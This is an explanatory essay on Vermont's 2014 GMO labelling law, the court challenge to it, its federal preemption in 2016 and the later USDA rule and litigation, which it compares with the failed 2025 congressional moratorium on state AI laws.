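# Vermont's GMO Labelling Law, Its Federal Preemption, and the Proposed Preemption of State AI Laws

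## Federal preemption and Vermont's labelling law of 2014

Under the Supremacy Clause of the US Constitution, federal law overrides state laws that conflict with it. This is called federal preemption. In July 2016 Congress used this power to end Act 120, a Vermont law requiring labels on genetically engineered (GE) food, four weeks after it took effect. Since 2025 members of Congress and the White House have tried to override state laws on artificial intelligence, and the Vermont case has come up in that debate as a precedent.

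In *Grocery Manufacturers Association v. Sorrell* (2015), the case that tested Act 120, the U.S. District Court for the District of Vermont distinguished three forms of preemption. Express preemption comes from an express preemption clause, which specifies the state laws that a federal statute overrides. The other two forms are implied. Field preemption exists where Congress has regulated a subject so thoroughly that it left the states no room. Conflict preemption exists where it is impossible to comply with both federal and state law, or where the state law obstructs Congress's purpose. In areas that states have traditionally regulated, such as food labelling, judges presume that Congress did not mean to displace state law unless it made that intention "clear and manifest".

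Federal rules also differ in how much they leave to the states. A federal floor is a minimum that states may exceed, as many do with the minimum wage. A federal ceiling bars states from requiring more than the federal rule does. A statute may also contain a savings clause, which protects named kinds of state law from preemption. Companies that sell nationally usually want a ceiling, because without one they may have to comply with a patchwork of different state rules.

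In 2014 no federal rule specifically addressed the labelling of genetically engineered (GE) food, commonly called GMO food, which comes from organisms whose genetic material scientists have changed by laboratory techniques. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which is responsible for most food labels, had the authority to require disclosure. An FDA officer told Vermont legislators that the agency had not required it because it did not consider GE foods materially different from their traditional counterparts. The FDA offered only non-binding guidance for companies that wanted to label voluntarily.

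### What Act 120 required

Vermont's House first passed the bill by 99 votes to 42 in May 2013. In April 2014 the Senate passed it by 28 to 2 and the House passed it again by 114 to 30, as Gillam (2014) reported for Reuters in *Vermont lawmakers send GMO food-labeling law to governor*. Governor Peter Shumlin signed it on 8 May 2014, and food companies had until 1 July 2016 to comply.

The Act defined GE food by how it was made. The definition included any food from an organism whose genetic material had been changed by recombinant DNA and similar techniques, or by fusing cells from different taxonomic groups in ways that do not happen in nature. The finished product did not need to contain altered genetic material, so sugar refined from GE beets counted, as did GE sweetcorn.

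A packaged, processed food had to carry the words "produced with genetic engineering", or a weaker version that began with "partially" or "may be". Under the Vermont Attorney General's *Consumer Protection Rule 121*, which implemented the Act, a company could use "partially" only if GE material made up less than 75 percent of the food by weight. It could use "may be" only if it had made reasonable inquiries and still did not know whether the food was produced with genetic engineering. The company did not have to say which ingredient came from a GE crop, and it could add that the FDA sees no material difference between GE food and other food. Shops had to put up a sign for loose fruit and vegetables.

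A separate provision stopped manufacturers from describing GE food as "natural", "naturally made", "naturally grown", "all natural" or "any words of similar import". The Act did not define any of these terms.

The exemptions were broad. Processed food needed no label if GE material made up no more than 0.9 percent of its total weight. Restaurant meals and alcoholic drinks were exempt, as were meat, milk and eggs from non-GE animals that had eaten GE feed. The rule also exempted packaged food containing meat or poultry if the US Department of Agriculture had to approve its label. A tin of vegetable soup made with GE maize could therefore need a label when a tin of beef soup made with the same maize did not. A company could also avoid the label by obtaining a sworn statement from its supplier that nobody had knowingly used GE material.

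Violations carried a civil penalty of up to $1,000 per day per product, regardless of how many packages were on the shelf. Enforcement was to be lenient at first. The Vermont Attorney General would presume that any unlabelled packaged food on sale before 1 January 2017 had left the manufacturer before the law took effect, unless there was evidence otherwise. Retailers would get a notice and 30 days to correct violations.

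### The case for the label and the scientific objection

Vermont's legislature wanted shoppers to be able to avoid possible health risks, consider environmental effects and follow their religious beliefs. It also wanted to stop companies from misleading people with the word "natural". The legislature found that the FDA does not test GE foods itself and relies on research submitted by manufacturers, who finance or conduct most of it. It cited conflicting studies on health and the lack of long-term epidemiological studies in the United States. Its environmental concerns included the loss of crop diversity and the spread of GE pollen to organic fields.

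Opponents of mandatory labels argued that GE foods pose no added risk, so a compulsory label would alarm people for no reason. The American Association for the Advancement of Science opposed mandatory labels in 2012, and a 2016 review by the National Academies of Sciences found no substantiated evidence that GE foods were less healthy or less safe. However, *Direct and Indirect Effects of Mandatory GMO Disclosure* (Adalja, Liaukonytė and colleagues, 2021) cites polls in which 49 percent of American adults thought GE foods were worse for health and 88 percent strongly favoured labels.

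The objection is strongest against the health findings, though the National Academies' review came out two years after Vermont's vote. It is weaker against the other grounds, because someone who opposes genetic engineering for religious reasons, or who worries about cross-pollination, may want to know how a food was produced whether or not it is safe to eat. The harder question was whether a mandatory label would itself suggest danger, and in 2014 nobody had evidence on this from a real market.

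### Maine, Connecticut and the patchwork

Connecticut and Maine passed labelling laws in June 2013, before Vermont, but each law would take effect only if other states passed similar ones, as the law firm Keller and Heckman explained in *Vermont Legislature Passes GMO Labeling Bill* (2014). Connecticut's required similar laws in four more states, which had to include at least one on its border and have more than 20 million people between them. Maine's required similar laws in four other contiguous states. These trigger clauses spared either state from facing the food industry's lawyers alone, but they also meant that neither law ever came into force.

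Voters had rejected labelling in California in 2012, in Washington in 2013, and in Oregon and Colorado in 2014. Vermont's law had no trigger clause, so it was the only one that companies would have to obey. The patchwork of state laws that the industry complained of was therefore still a forecast in 2016, but the forecast had some basis. Legislators in 25 states introduced 70 bills on GE labelling in that year's sessions, according to figures cited in *Mandatory labels can improve attitudes toward genetically engineered food* (Kolodinsky and Lusk, 2018).

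### Grocery Manufacturers Association v. Sorrell

Four trade associations, led by the Grocery Manufacturers Association, sued Vermont's attorney general, William Sorrell, and three other officials. They asked for a preliminary injunction, an order suspending the law until trial. The state asked the court to dismiss the case. Chief Judge Christina Reiss ruled on both requests on 27 April 2015, and the outcome varied by claim.

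The associations mainly argued that the label violated the First Amendment by compelling their members to speak. The outcome depended on how strictly the court would review the law. The associations wanted strict scrutiny, which would have required a compelling government interest. The state relied on *Zauderer*, a 1985 Supreme Court case about lawyers' advertising, which allows states to require factual and uncontroversial commercial disclosures that are reasonably related to their interests. Reiss rejected strict scrutiny. In the judge's view, the label conveyed a fact, and a fierce debate over whether to require a disclosure does not make the disclosed fact controversial.

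A 1996 precedent had looked like a threat to the state on this point. The federal appeals court for the region had sided with dairy companies against an earlier Vermont law that required labels on milk from cows treated with a growth hormone. Vermont had defended that law on consumer curiosity alone, which the court held was too weak a reason. The state said that it had drafted Act 120 with this defeat in mind, which helps explain the act's long findings on health, environment and religion. Reiss accepted that these findings went beyond curiosity, applied *Zauderer* and concluded that the label requirement met its test. The claim could still go to trial, because the proper level of scrutiny was open to reasonable debate and the factual record was thin, but the associations had not shown that they were likely to win it.

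The associations had a much stronger case against the ban on "natural". Restricting speech needs a stronger justification than requiring a disclosure, and Vermont had banned the word without defining it. Reiss reasoned that if "natural" meant free of human interference, the use of greenhouses, fertiliser and grafting would disqualify almost every food on sale. She found that the associations were likely to succeed on this claim, and also on their claim that "any words of similar import" was too vague to obey.

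The associations made the patchwork argument in their Commerce Clause claim. The Constitution gives Congress power over interstate commerce, and courts infer from this that states may not discriminate against it or burden it excessively. The associations said that their members would have to relabel nationwide and would face conflicting rules from state to state. Reiss dismissed most of this claim, relying on a 2001 decision that upheld Vermont's labelling requirement for products containing mercury. Act 120 did not regulate labels in other states, so a company that changed its packaging nationwide did so by choice. The associations also needed to show an actual conflict with another state's law, and no other state had a GE labelling law in force. The challenge to the ban on "natural" survived in part because the ban, as written, applied to advertising across the country and on the internet.

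The associations first argued that the federal food and nutrition labelling statutes preempted Vermont's law. These statutes override certain state requirements that are "not identical" to federal ones. Judge Reiss dismissed the claim because there was no federal requirement on GE labels for Vermont's to differ from. Reiss accepted that the plea for uniform labels made "economic sense, and perhaps common sense as well", but Congress had long tolerated differing state rules on food. Reiss also observed that a bill then before Congress to override state GE labelling laws would hardly be necessary if existing law already did so.

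The federal meat and poultry inspection statutes, by contrast, forbid state labelling requirements "in addition to, or different than" their own, so they preempted Act 120 for the products they cover. This mattered little in practice, because the attorney general's rule had exempted such products a week earlier and the associations had not named any member that made a meat or poultry product outside the exemptions. The opinion is inconsistent on whether this claim was likely to succeed. In one passage Reiss declines to find that it was, for lack of evidence, but in a later one she lists it among the claims likely to succeed.

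The U.S. District Court for the District of Vermont denied the injunction because the associations had to show both a likely win and irreparable harm, and they did not show both for the same claim. Their evidence of harm concerned the cost of relabelling, which was part of the claim they were likely to lose. On the word "natural", they offered no evidence that any member was using it on a GE product. The whole Act therefore stood until trial, and companies had 14 months to prepare.

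### What companies did

The lawsuit produced evidence on costs, though none of it was cross-examined. PepsiCo had about 1,700 separate stock items and ConAgra tens of thousands. The large manufacturers said that redesigning a package would take 20 to 26 weeks and that they would need separate inventories for Vermont. Testifying for the state, Ben & Jerry's put the cost of the label itself at $500 per item, and Clif Bar put it at $500 to $1,950. At those rates, relabelling PepsiCo's whole range would have cost roughly $0.9 million to $3.3 million. If the manufacturers were right, the main expense was keeping Vermont's stock separate.

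In March 2016 a Senate bill to replace state labelling laws with a voluntary national scheme failed. Within days General Mills, Kellogg's, Mars, ConAgra and PepsiCo announced that they would put GE labels on their products nationwide, as Adalja and colleagues recount. The big cereal brands began in April. Vermont, with about 625,000 people, had in effect determined the wording on national packaging. The companies did little to publicise the change, the wording was inconspicuous, and few shoppers outside Vermont knew about it. General Mills and Campbell were still labelling voluntarily in 2018, citing consumer demand for transparency.

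Some manufacturers changed their ingredients instead. Almost all American beet sugar is GE, while cane sugar is not. Buyers treated the two as the same product until mid-2016, when refined cane sugar began to sell at a premium.

### Vermont as a natural experiment

Because only Vermont brought in the label, economists could compare it with the rest of the country. Kolodinsky and Lusk compared attitudes, using 7,871 survey responses from Vermont and elsewhere, collected in three rounds before July 2016 and two after. On a five-point scale, average opposition fell from 3.85 to 3.62 in Vermont and rose slightly, from 3.23 to 3.27, in the rest of the country. The two changes differ by about 0.28 points, or about 7 percent of Vermont's starting level. Kolodinsky and Lusk report a 19 percent fall in opposition, based on a version of the model that lets Vermont and the other states follow separate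 trends over time, which raises the estimate to 0.59 points.

There are two reasons to be careful with that number. First, the two groups answered different questions. Vermonters were asked by telephone whether they supported or opposed GMOs in the food supply, while the national sample was asked online how worried they were about GE food as a health hazard over the next two weeks. The method allows for a constant gap between the answers, but not for answers that move differently over time. Second, much of the measured fall depends on a peak just before the labels arrived. Opposition in Vermont jumped to 4.01 in March 2016, dropped to 3.47 that November and returned to 3.72 by March 2017, close to its March 2014 level of 3.74. The national average was 3.19 in both March 2014 and March 2017.

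Kolodinsky and Lusk argue that Vermont had no campaigns to sway opinion, because the law was passed by the legislature, not by ballot. But Adalja and colleagues interviewed organisers who had run such campaigns, and also describe state-sponsored publicity, so the peak may reflect those efforts. The surveys do support the more modest point that labels did not make Vermonters lastingly more hostile to GE food. This may not hold elsewhere, because Vermont was unusual in passing such a law at all. Lusk told Popular Science in *Labeling GMOs might not actually make them seem scarier* that "there is no way to know for sure."

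Adalja and colleagues studied purchases, using scanner data on breakfast cereal from more than 10,000 grocery stores between 2012 and 2017. They found no detectable change in demand in Vermont once the labels appeared. The published version, *GMO and non-GMO labeling effects*, reports the same result. Earlier research, mostly surveys and laboratory experiments, had suggested that people would pay on average over 40 percent more for non-GE food. Adalja and colleagues attribute the lack of change to the voluntary "Non-GMO Project Verified" mark, which shoppers who wanted to avoid GE ingredients were already looking for.

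The political fight over labelling shifted sales towards non-GMO cereal. Adalja and colleagues compared Vermont with a "synthetic Vermont", a weighted mix of Maine counties whose cereal purchases had tracked Vermont's before the House vote of May 2013. After the vote, the share of cereal sold with the voluntary non-GMO mark rose by about 1.6 percentage points more in Vermont than in the synthetic version, from a base of only a few percent. Prices and product ranges did not diverge. Across the country, new non-GMO cereals also sold better in states and months with more Google searches for "GMO", although searches may partly reflect existing tastes.

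The finding that the labels themselves had no effect is the less secure of the two. It covers one type of food, and the big cereal companies labelled nationwide, so there was no unlabelled state to compare with Vermont. The comparison depends on Vermonters noticing labels that shoppers elsewhere overlooked. *Natural Selections*, an article in the University of Wisconsin–Madison magazine *Grow*, describes another scanner-data study that used Oregon and Washington as controls rather than New Hampshire, because New Hampshire shares wholesalers, shoppers and news outlets with Vermont. Spillover between neighbouring states would tend to hide an effect, but Adalja and colleagues still found that non-GMO purchases rose more on Vermont's side of the border than on the other, by 0.3 to 2.2 percentage points depending on the media market.

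## The federal law of 2016 that replaced Vermont's

Members of Congress made three main attempts to override Act 120. The first two bills would have ended state labels and left disclosure voluntary, and neither passed the Senate. The third required disclosure but left the details to the US Department of Agriculture (USDA). As a result, Vermont's requirement ended the day President Obama signed the law, and the federal one did not become mandatory for more than five years.

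### The House bill and the "DARK Act"

Representative Mike Pompeo of Kansas introduced H.R. 1599, the Safe and Accurate Food Labeling Act, in March 2015. The House passed it on 23 July by 275 votes to 150. The bill would have barred states from requiring GE labels, and it would not have created a general federal duty to disclose GE ingredients. Companies that wanted to sell food as GE-free could have used a certification scheme overseen by USDA and modelled on its organic programme. The Senate never voted on the bill.

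Critics called H.R. 1599 the "DARK Act" ("Deny Americans the Right to Know"). Campaigners had used the name in 2014 for an earlier version, which Pompeo introduced a month before Vermont's governor signed Act 120. They later applied it to the Senate's voluntary bill, and some used it for the law that passed, although that law requires disclosure. Craig (2017), in *Labeling Genetically-Engineered Foods*, mistakenly gives the final law the House bill's official title.

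The food industry argued mainly that differing state rules would be costly. In a report quoted by Craig, the House Agriculture Committee likewise warned that conflicting state laws would interfere with interstate commerce and raise prices. The committee also preferred to label non-GE food, reasoning that it was the exception. By a 2016 press estimate, 75 to 80 percent of American foods contained GE ingredients, so a mandatory label would have gone on most packages. Food and biotechnology companies spent about $100 million in 2015 fighting state labelling requirements, according to New York Times reporting that Craig cites.

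Five weeks before the vote, Vermont told a House subcommittee why it opposed H.R. 1599. In *Testimony of Vermont Assistant Attorney General Todd Daloz* (2015), Daloz said that a draft of the bill would "impose preemption without concurrent federal action". Under the draft, any federal label would be discretionary, and possible only if the government found a GE food "materially different" from its parent variety. State laws would end on enactment, but the certification scheme could not begin until regulations were issued.

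Daloz was open to a national label, even one that might eventually replace state labels, but objected to ending state laws before any had taken effect, because Congress would then have no experience to learn from. Daloz gave several examples of federal rules that had grown out of state ones. After New York made chain restaurants post calorie counts, other places copied the rule, and the restaurant industry's association came to support a national version. Vermont passed a credit reporting law after agencies wrongly listed hundreds of residents as tax defaulters in 1991. When Congress later legislated on credit reporting, it left certain existing state laws in place.

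The two sides were partly arguing about different things. The patchwork argument is a reason for having one rule, but either a mandatory or a voluntary federal label would have removed the patchwork. This made a compromise possible in the Senate.

### The Senate compromise

Pat Roberts, the Kansas Republican who chaired the Senate Agriculture Committee, first proposed a bill that would have overridden state labelling laws and relied on voluntary disclosure. It needed 60 votes to end debate, but on 16 March 2016 it got 48, with 49 senators against. Vermont's Act 120 was due to take effect 15 weeks later.

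On 23 June Roberts and Debbie Stabenow of Michigan, the committee's senior Democrat, announced a compromise. It would still end state labelling laws, but it would make disclosure mandatory and let companies use a scannable code instead of words on the package. The Senate passed the bill by 63 votes to 30 on 7 July, and the House passed it by 306 to 117 on 14 July. Obama signed it on 29 July.

The senators had put their text into S. 764, an unrelated bill that both chambers had passed in different forms in 2015. The *National Bioengineered Food Disclosure Standard* (2016) therefore still has an official title about the National Sea Grant College Program, which funds marine research. The trade associations' appeal in the Vermont case was still pending when Congress enacted the law, so no appeals court decided whether Vermont's label was constitutional.

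### What the law requires

Congress defined bioengineered food as food containing genetic material modified through laboratory recombinant DNA techniques, in a way that conventional breeding could not produce and that does not occur in nature. Vermont's definition had depended on how the food was made rather than what it contained, so it covered some foods that the federal definition might not.

In a few cases the federal law covers more than Vermont's did. It can apply to meat soups that Vermont exempted, if broth is the main ingredient and a vegetable is the second. Like Vermont, Congress excluded restaurant food, and it did not count meat or milk as bioengineered merely because the animal had eaten GE feed. Congress also excluded very small manufacturers.

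The manufacturer chooses whether to disclose in text, with a symbol or through an electronic link such as a QR code. Next to a link, the package must carry a telephone number and the words "Scan here for more food information", or an equivalent if the technology changes. This wording does not mention genetic engineering, so this option informs only shoppers who scan or call. Congress recognised that links might not work well in shops, so it ordered USDA to study the problem within a year and to provide "additional and comparable options" if shoppers would not have sufficient access to the information.

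Enforcement is weak. A company breaks the law if it knowingly fails to disclose, and USDA can audit its records and must publish a summary of the results. But the department cannot recall a product over a missing disclosure. Craig points out that Congress specified no penalty, whereas Act 120 had provided for daily fines.

### Why Vermont's law ended at once

The law has two express preemption clauses. Section 293(e) applies to foods covered by the federal disclosure standard and bars any state disclosure requirement that is "not identical" to the federal one. A state therefore cannot require more disclosure than the federal standard does, though the clause implies that a state could copy the federal requirement into its own law.

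If this had been the only clause, Vermont could have argued that its law remained in force until USDA wrote the standard. Judge Reiss had relied on similar reasoning in 2015.

Section 295 removed that argument. It bars states from making or keeping any requirement about labelling food or seed as genetically engineered, whether or not a federal standard is in place. Keller and Heckman's *President Obama Signs S. 764 into Law* describes this clause as the broader of the two and concludes that it appears to preempt all state GE labelling laws, including Vermont's. Congress set no later starting date for the section, so it applied from 29 July 2016. Three days later, USDA wrote to all 50 governors, advising them to review the new law before taking any action on GE labels.

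The duty to disclose, by contrast, could not begin until USDA had decided what companies must do, and Congress gave the department two years to write the regulations. The 2016 law therefore met only part of Vermont's objection. It promised a federal requirement but ended the state one before the replacement was ready.

There is also a permanent gap, because section 295 stops states from requiring labels on some foods that the federal disclosure duty does not cover. It applies to restaurant food and seed, for example, which are exempt from the duty. It also uses the wider term "genetically engineered", while the duty uses "bioengineered". One commenter told USDA that the federal definition might exclude some foods made by newer methods such as gene editing. USDA replied that preemption extends beyond bioengineering labels and saw no need to change the definition.

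Section 296, a savings clause, preserves "any remedy created by a State or Federal statutory or common law right". Craig reads this as letting states penalise companies that break the federal disclosure rules, or letting consumers sue them. Courts have read similar wording in federal medical device law the same way. On this reading, states could supply the penalties that Congress left out, but they could not set different disclosure rules or restore Vermont's label. Craig also expected consumers to remain free to sue under state law over GE food sold as organic. Claims about the word "natural" were less certain, because a state ban on the word could itself count as a GE labelling requirement.

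### A bottle of soybean oil

In July 2016, for example, Act 120 required refined soybean oil made entirely from GE soybeans to carry the words "produced with genetic engineering" if it was sold in Vermont. The exemptions that Daloz listed for Congress did not include refined oil.

From 29 July 2016, neither state nor federal law required the company to label the bottle. It could keep the label, as some manufacturers did. For foods in general, this period without a mandatory label lasted almost five and a half years.

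USDA began its public consultation in June 2017 with 30 questions, which drew more than 112,000 responses. It published the final rule, the *National Bioengineered Food Disclosure Standard* (2018), on 21 December 2018, nearly five months after the deadline Congress had set. The rule became fully mandatory on 1 January 2022.

Even then the oil needed no label. Refining breaks down or removes most of the DNA, and USDA had asked the public whether to count every food made from a bioengineered crop as bioengineered or to exempt foods in which common tests no longer detected modified genetic material. The department chose the exemption, with some changes. An oil company could rely on tests of the product, or on records showing that it used a refining process already validated to make the material undetectable. Once a company had validated the process, it did not have to test each batch.

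Corn oil was exempt too, as DTN's *GMO Labeling Rule Must Change by 2028* (2026) notes. The Center for Food Safety's *Federal Court Sides with the Public's Right to Know* (2026) estimates that highly processed products such as sodas and cooking oils account for about 70 percent of all GE food ingredients. The Center is an advocacy group that sued over the exemption, so its figure is best treated as rough, but the exemption did cover some of the most common uses of GE crops.

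Section 295 barred Vermont from requiring a label on the oil, even if the oil fell outside the federal standard, because it was still "produced using genetic engineering". Section 293(e) alone would not have barred a state label requirement in that case.

### The lawsuit over USDA's rule

After its study of scannable links, USDA concluded that the links would not give shoppers adequate access to the disclosure "under ordinary shopping conditions at this time". In response, it added a text-message option but still let companies comply by using a link alone. USDA argued that Congress had mandated the link option and that the department had no authority to remove it.

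In July 2020 the grocery chain Natural Grocers, the Center for Food Safety and six other retailers and campaign groups sued USDA. They challenged the exemption for refined foods, the link and text-message options, and the requirement to use the word "bioengineered" instead of "GMO", which was more familiar to shoppers. The American Farm Bureau Federation and two sugar beet associations joined the case on USDA's side. Natural Grocers, which had 162 stores and tried not to stock GE products, said the exemption forced it to spend money finding out which refined foods came from GE crops.

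In September 2022 Judge James Donato of the federal district court in San Francisco ruled that the link and text-message options were unlawful, but left them in force while USDA reconsidered them. He rejected the other two claims. The plaintiffs appealed, and the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, decided the case, *Natural Grocers v. Rollins*, on 31 October 2025.

The three judges unanimously held that USDA had misread the statute on refined foods. A food "contains" modified genetic material if the material is in it, whether or not a particular test can find it. Tests differ in sensitivity, and USDA had accepted that a better test could bring an exempt food under the rule. The judges also noted that a company using a validated refining process could keep its exemption even if newer tests could find the material.

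However, the Ninth Circuit refused to order labels on all refined foods made from GE crops. Congress had told USDA to decide how much of a bioengineered substance makes a food count as bioengineered. The judges said the department could use this power to set a threshold, perhaps at the limit of what a chosen test can detect. But USDA had not relied on this power in 2018, and a court can uphold an agency's discretionary decision only for the reasons the agency gave at the time. Although the plaintiffs had won on the law, USDA might still reach much the same result by setting such a threshold.

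The judges upheld the word "bioengineered", partly because Congress had used it and partly because it is arguably narrower than "genetically engineered". They also told the district court to end the link and text-message options from a future date, to give companies time to adjust.

When the case returned to the district court, the government said in filings that USDA's error on refined foods was "minor" and that USDA "could adopt the same rule on remand" (Begley, Schultz and Howard, 2026, *USDA Bioengineered Food Disclosure Rulemaking Timeline Takes Shape*). It agreed that the exemption could end on 1 January 2028 but wanted to keep the link and text-message options for another year. It also said that USDA was conducting a new study of how well shoppers can use digital disclosures, which it expected to finish in the winter.

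On 3 August 2026 the district court ordered the exemption and both digital options to end on 1 January 2028, rejecting the government's request for more time. USDA planned to propose a new definition of bioengineered food that summer, finalize it by the end of 2026, and issue a proposal on digital disclosure in spring 2027. It had not yet proposed the definition on 24 August, when Begley and Schultz (2026), in *Court Sets January 1, 2028 Deadline*, advised manufacturers to prepare in case replacement rules were not ready in time.

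Until that date the soybean oil can stay unlabelled under the existing rule. Whether it needs a label afterwards depends on the threshold that USDA sets. If the department ties the threshold to what tests can detect, refined oil could remain exempt. If no new rule is in force by then, companies that rely on the current exemption will have to change their labelling, nearly eleven and a half years after Vermont's requirement ended.

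## The 2025 proposal to bar states from regulating AI

In 2016 Congress replaced Vermont's GMO labelling law with a weaker federal one. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their laws on artificial intelligence for ten years, without setting federal rules to replace them. In July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban, and a second attempt to pass one failed in December.

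### Section 43201(c)

The ban was section 43201(c) of *H.R. 1*, the budget bill known as the One Big Beautiful Bill Act. The House passed the bill on 22 May by 215 votes to 214, as the privacy professionals' association IAPP reported in *Proposed moratorium on state-level AI regulation heads to US Senate*.

The section would have imposed a ten-year moratorium, starting when the bill became law, on enforcing any state or local law "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems in interstate commerce. States could still have passed such laws, but they could not have enforced them until the moratorium ended. The moratorium would also have covered laws already in force.

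The proposal's definitions were broad. It defined an automated decision system as any process that uses machine learning, statistical modelling, data analytics or AI to produce a score, classification or recommendation that materially influences or replaces a human decision. That includes credit scoring and screening job applicants. An opinion piece on Fox News argued that it could also include social media feeds, so the moratorium might block laws in at least 12 states requiring parental consent or age checks for children on social media.

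One of the proposal's two exceptions, which the House added late, covered any provision whose violation carries a criminal penalty. For example, a state that made sexual deepfakes a crime could have kept prosecuting them, but a state that punished them only with civil fines might have lost that power.

The other exception covered laws that make AI easier to use. The main purpose and effect of such a law had to be removing legal obstacles to AI or speeding up procedures such as permits. It could not impose substantive requirements on AI unless they came from federal law or from a general law that treated comparable non-AI systems the same way. Any fee had to be reasonable and apply equally to comparable systems.

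Frazier and Thierer (2025), in *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium*, defended the proposal and listed these conditions as separate exceptions. On their reading, an ordinary consumer protection law would survive if it treated AI like anything else. But the House joined the conditions with "and", so a law had to meet all of them, and few consumer protection laws are mainly meant to help AI spread. General laws would have been safe only if courts decided that they did not "regulate" AI. Frazier and Thierer thought courts might well read the word that narrowly, given the usual presumption against preemption.

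The rest of section 43201 would have given the Commerce Department $500 million to modernise federal computer systems, partly with commercial AI. It placed no duties on AI developers. Existing federal law would still have applied to them, and Congress could have passed new rules during the ten years, but the bill did not require it to.

Estimates of how many state laws the proposal could affect varied. Reason's *Senate Votes 99–1 To Remove AI Moratorium from 'Big, Beautiful Bill'* put the number at nearly 100. The consumer group Public Citizen counted at least 200, including rules on self-driving cars, according to Bloomberg Government's *State Policymakers On Guard Against Future Federal AI Preemption* (2025).

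### The Senate versions and the 99–1 vote

Putting the moratorium in a budget reconciliation bill was attractive because such a bill needs only a simple majority in the Senate, while most bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster. But the Byrd rule bars provisions from reconciliation bills if they have no effect on the budget, or only an incidental one. The National Conference of State Legislatures argued that the moratorium broke this rule because its main effect was to limit the powers of states.

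Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, the Republican chair of the Senate Commerce Committee, therefore tied the ban to federal funding. Under the text the committee released on 5 June, a state would have to observe a ten-year "temporary pause" on AI regulation to be eligible for $500 million in new federal broadband grants. The Senate parliamentarian, who advises on the chamber's rules, concluded that this version complied with the Byrd rule, according to Inside Privacy's *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium for Now*.

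Opponents from both parties included 40 state attorneys general, 17 Republican governors, and legislators from all 50 states. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, feared the proposal would weaken state laws on privacy and children's safety online. On the last weekend of June, she and Cruz agreed on a compromise that would have cut the pause to five years and exempted certain state laws.

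Blackburn abandoned the deal on the Monday night. In a statement quoted in MeriTalk's *Senate Overwhelmingly Strikes AI Regulation Moratorium from Bill*, she said that the provision "could allow Big Tech to continue to exploit kids, creators, and conservatives". Early on 1 July the Senate adopted her amendment to remove the moratorium, with only Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, voting against the amendment. President Trump signed the budget bill, without the moratorium, on 4 July.

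Fewer senators opposed the idea than the margin suggests. Cruz had championed the moratorium but voted to remove it after the compromise failed. The Center for American Progress (2025) also warned against reading the vote as near-unanimous opposition to a ban on state AI laws. It attributed the defeat to how the drafters had shaped the proposal to fit the budget rules.

### The case for and against a moratorium

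Supporters mainly argued that a patchwork of state laws would hold back American AI companies. Legislators introduced more than 1,000 AI bills in the first five months of 2025, most of them in state legislatures. Frazier and Thierer cited two pending bills in New York and Illinois, each with its own reporting and audit requirements. They argued that a large company could absorb the compliance costs but a startup might not. They also credited the growth of the internet to Congress's decision in the 1990s not to regulate it. The supporters they named included Representative Jay Obernolte of California and Jared Polis, the Democratic governor of Colorado, who had signed the broadest state AI law in the country.

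Members of Congress who backed the provision also said that state rules would hinder competition with China, as Tuquero (2025) reported for PolitiFact. Some Republicans objected to large Democratic states such as California and New York deciding policy for the whole country. The moratorium was a top priority for Microsoft and Meta, and the White House technology advisers Michael Kratsios and David Sacks supported it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025).

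As with food labels, wanting one national rule did not settle what that rule should be, let alone that there should be no regulation, and opponents pressed this point. Blackburn said that Congress could not block state laws until it had passed its own on privacy and children's online safety. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*, Maria Cantwell of Washington, the committee's senior Democrat, defended state laws on robocalls, deepfakes and self-driving cars. Brookings' *States are legislating AI, but a moratorium could stall their progress* (2025) added that a moratorium could harm small and mid-sized businesses as well as consumers.

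Frazier and Thierer replied that state laws on fraud, discrimination and defective products would still protect people. Their argument depends on a generous reading of the proposal's exceptions.

On 20 May, two days before the US House vote, seven leaders of two Vermont House committees also objected in a letter to the state's delegation in Congress (Senators Bernie Sanders and Peter Welch and Representative Becca Balint). James, Campbell and colleagues (2025) said the moratorium would severely undermine Vermont's ability to protect privacy, prevent fraud and manage the siting and energy use of data centres. Their claim about data centres is the least certain, because section 43201(c) covered AI systems rather than the buildings that house them, although its definition did include hardware.

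The letter thanked the delegation for helping Vermont resist federal preemption before. It gave broadband infrastructure as the example and did not mention Act 120. Sanders and Welch both voted to strike out the moratorium.

### What Fu and Phillips-Robins drew from Vermont

The food law did come up that September in *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?* (Fu and Phillips-Robins, 2025), an article from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank. Fu and Phillips-Robins examined how Congress had treated earlier technologies, from aircraft to nuclear power, and found that Congress usually preempts state law to stop conflicting rules from fragmenting a national industry, to draw on federal expertise, or to restrain an outlier state whose rules would otherwise bind everyone. Vermont was their clearest example of an outlier.

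Fu and Phillips-Robins argued that it is not enough for one state's rule to differ from the rest. The rule must also be flawed in substance and have a real prospect of becoming the national standard in practice. They judged that Vermont met all three conditions. It stood alone, most experts saw no added risk in GE food, and many believed that prominent labels would confuse shoppers. The trigger laws in Connecticut and Maine, and the proposals pending in about half the states, made the rule likely to spread. They concluded that the food industry worried more about the rule's content and likely spread than about a single state.

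They then applied the same conditions to AI. California's governor had vetoed SB-1047, a bill on extreme risks from AI, which left Colorado as the best candidate for an outlier. Colorado's AI Act, then due to take effect on 30 June 2026, covered systems used for important decisions in areas such as hiring, housing and health care. Developers would have to document their systems, assess them for bias and take reasonable care to prevent discrimination, or face liability.

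Fu and Phillips-Robins thought Colorado arguably met the first two conditions. No other state had gone as far, and even Polis had reservations about the law. But the law had not spread. Virginia's governor had vetoed a similar bill, and Texas had severely narrowed another before passing it. Fu and Phillips-Robins concluded that "universal preemption is likely unnecessary for now".

They also did not find the feared patchwork of state laws. States passed 107 AI laws in 2024, but most were narrow. For example, 22 states banned using AI to make child sexual abuse material or other non-consensual sexual images, 17 restricted AI in political advertising or required its disclosure, and 16 set up bodies to study AI.

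Fu and Phillips-Robins saw a stronger case for federal rules on how companies develop the most capable models. Developers sell the same model across the country, and the federal government has security expertise that states lack. They suggested that Congress begin with transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protection. They also saw the Vermont case as a reason for patience, because Congress had stepped in quickly in 2016 and could do so again if a state imposed unacceptable costs on the whole industry.

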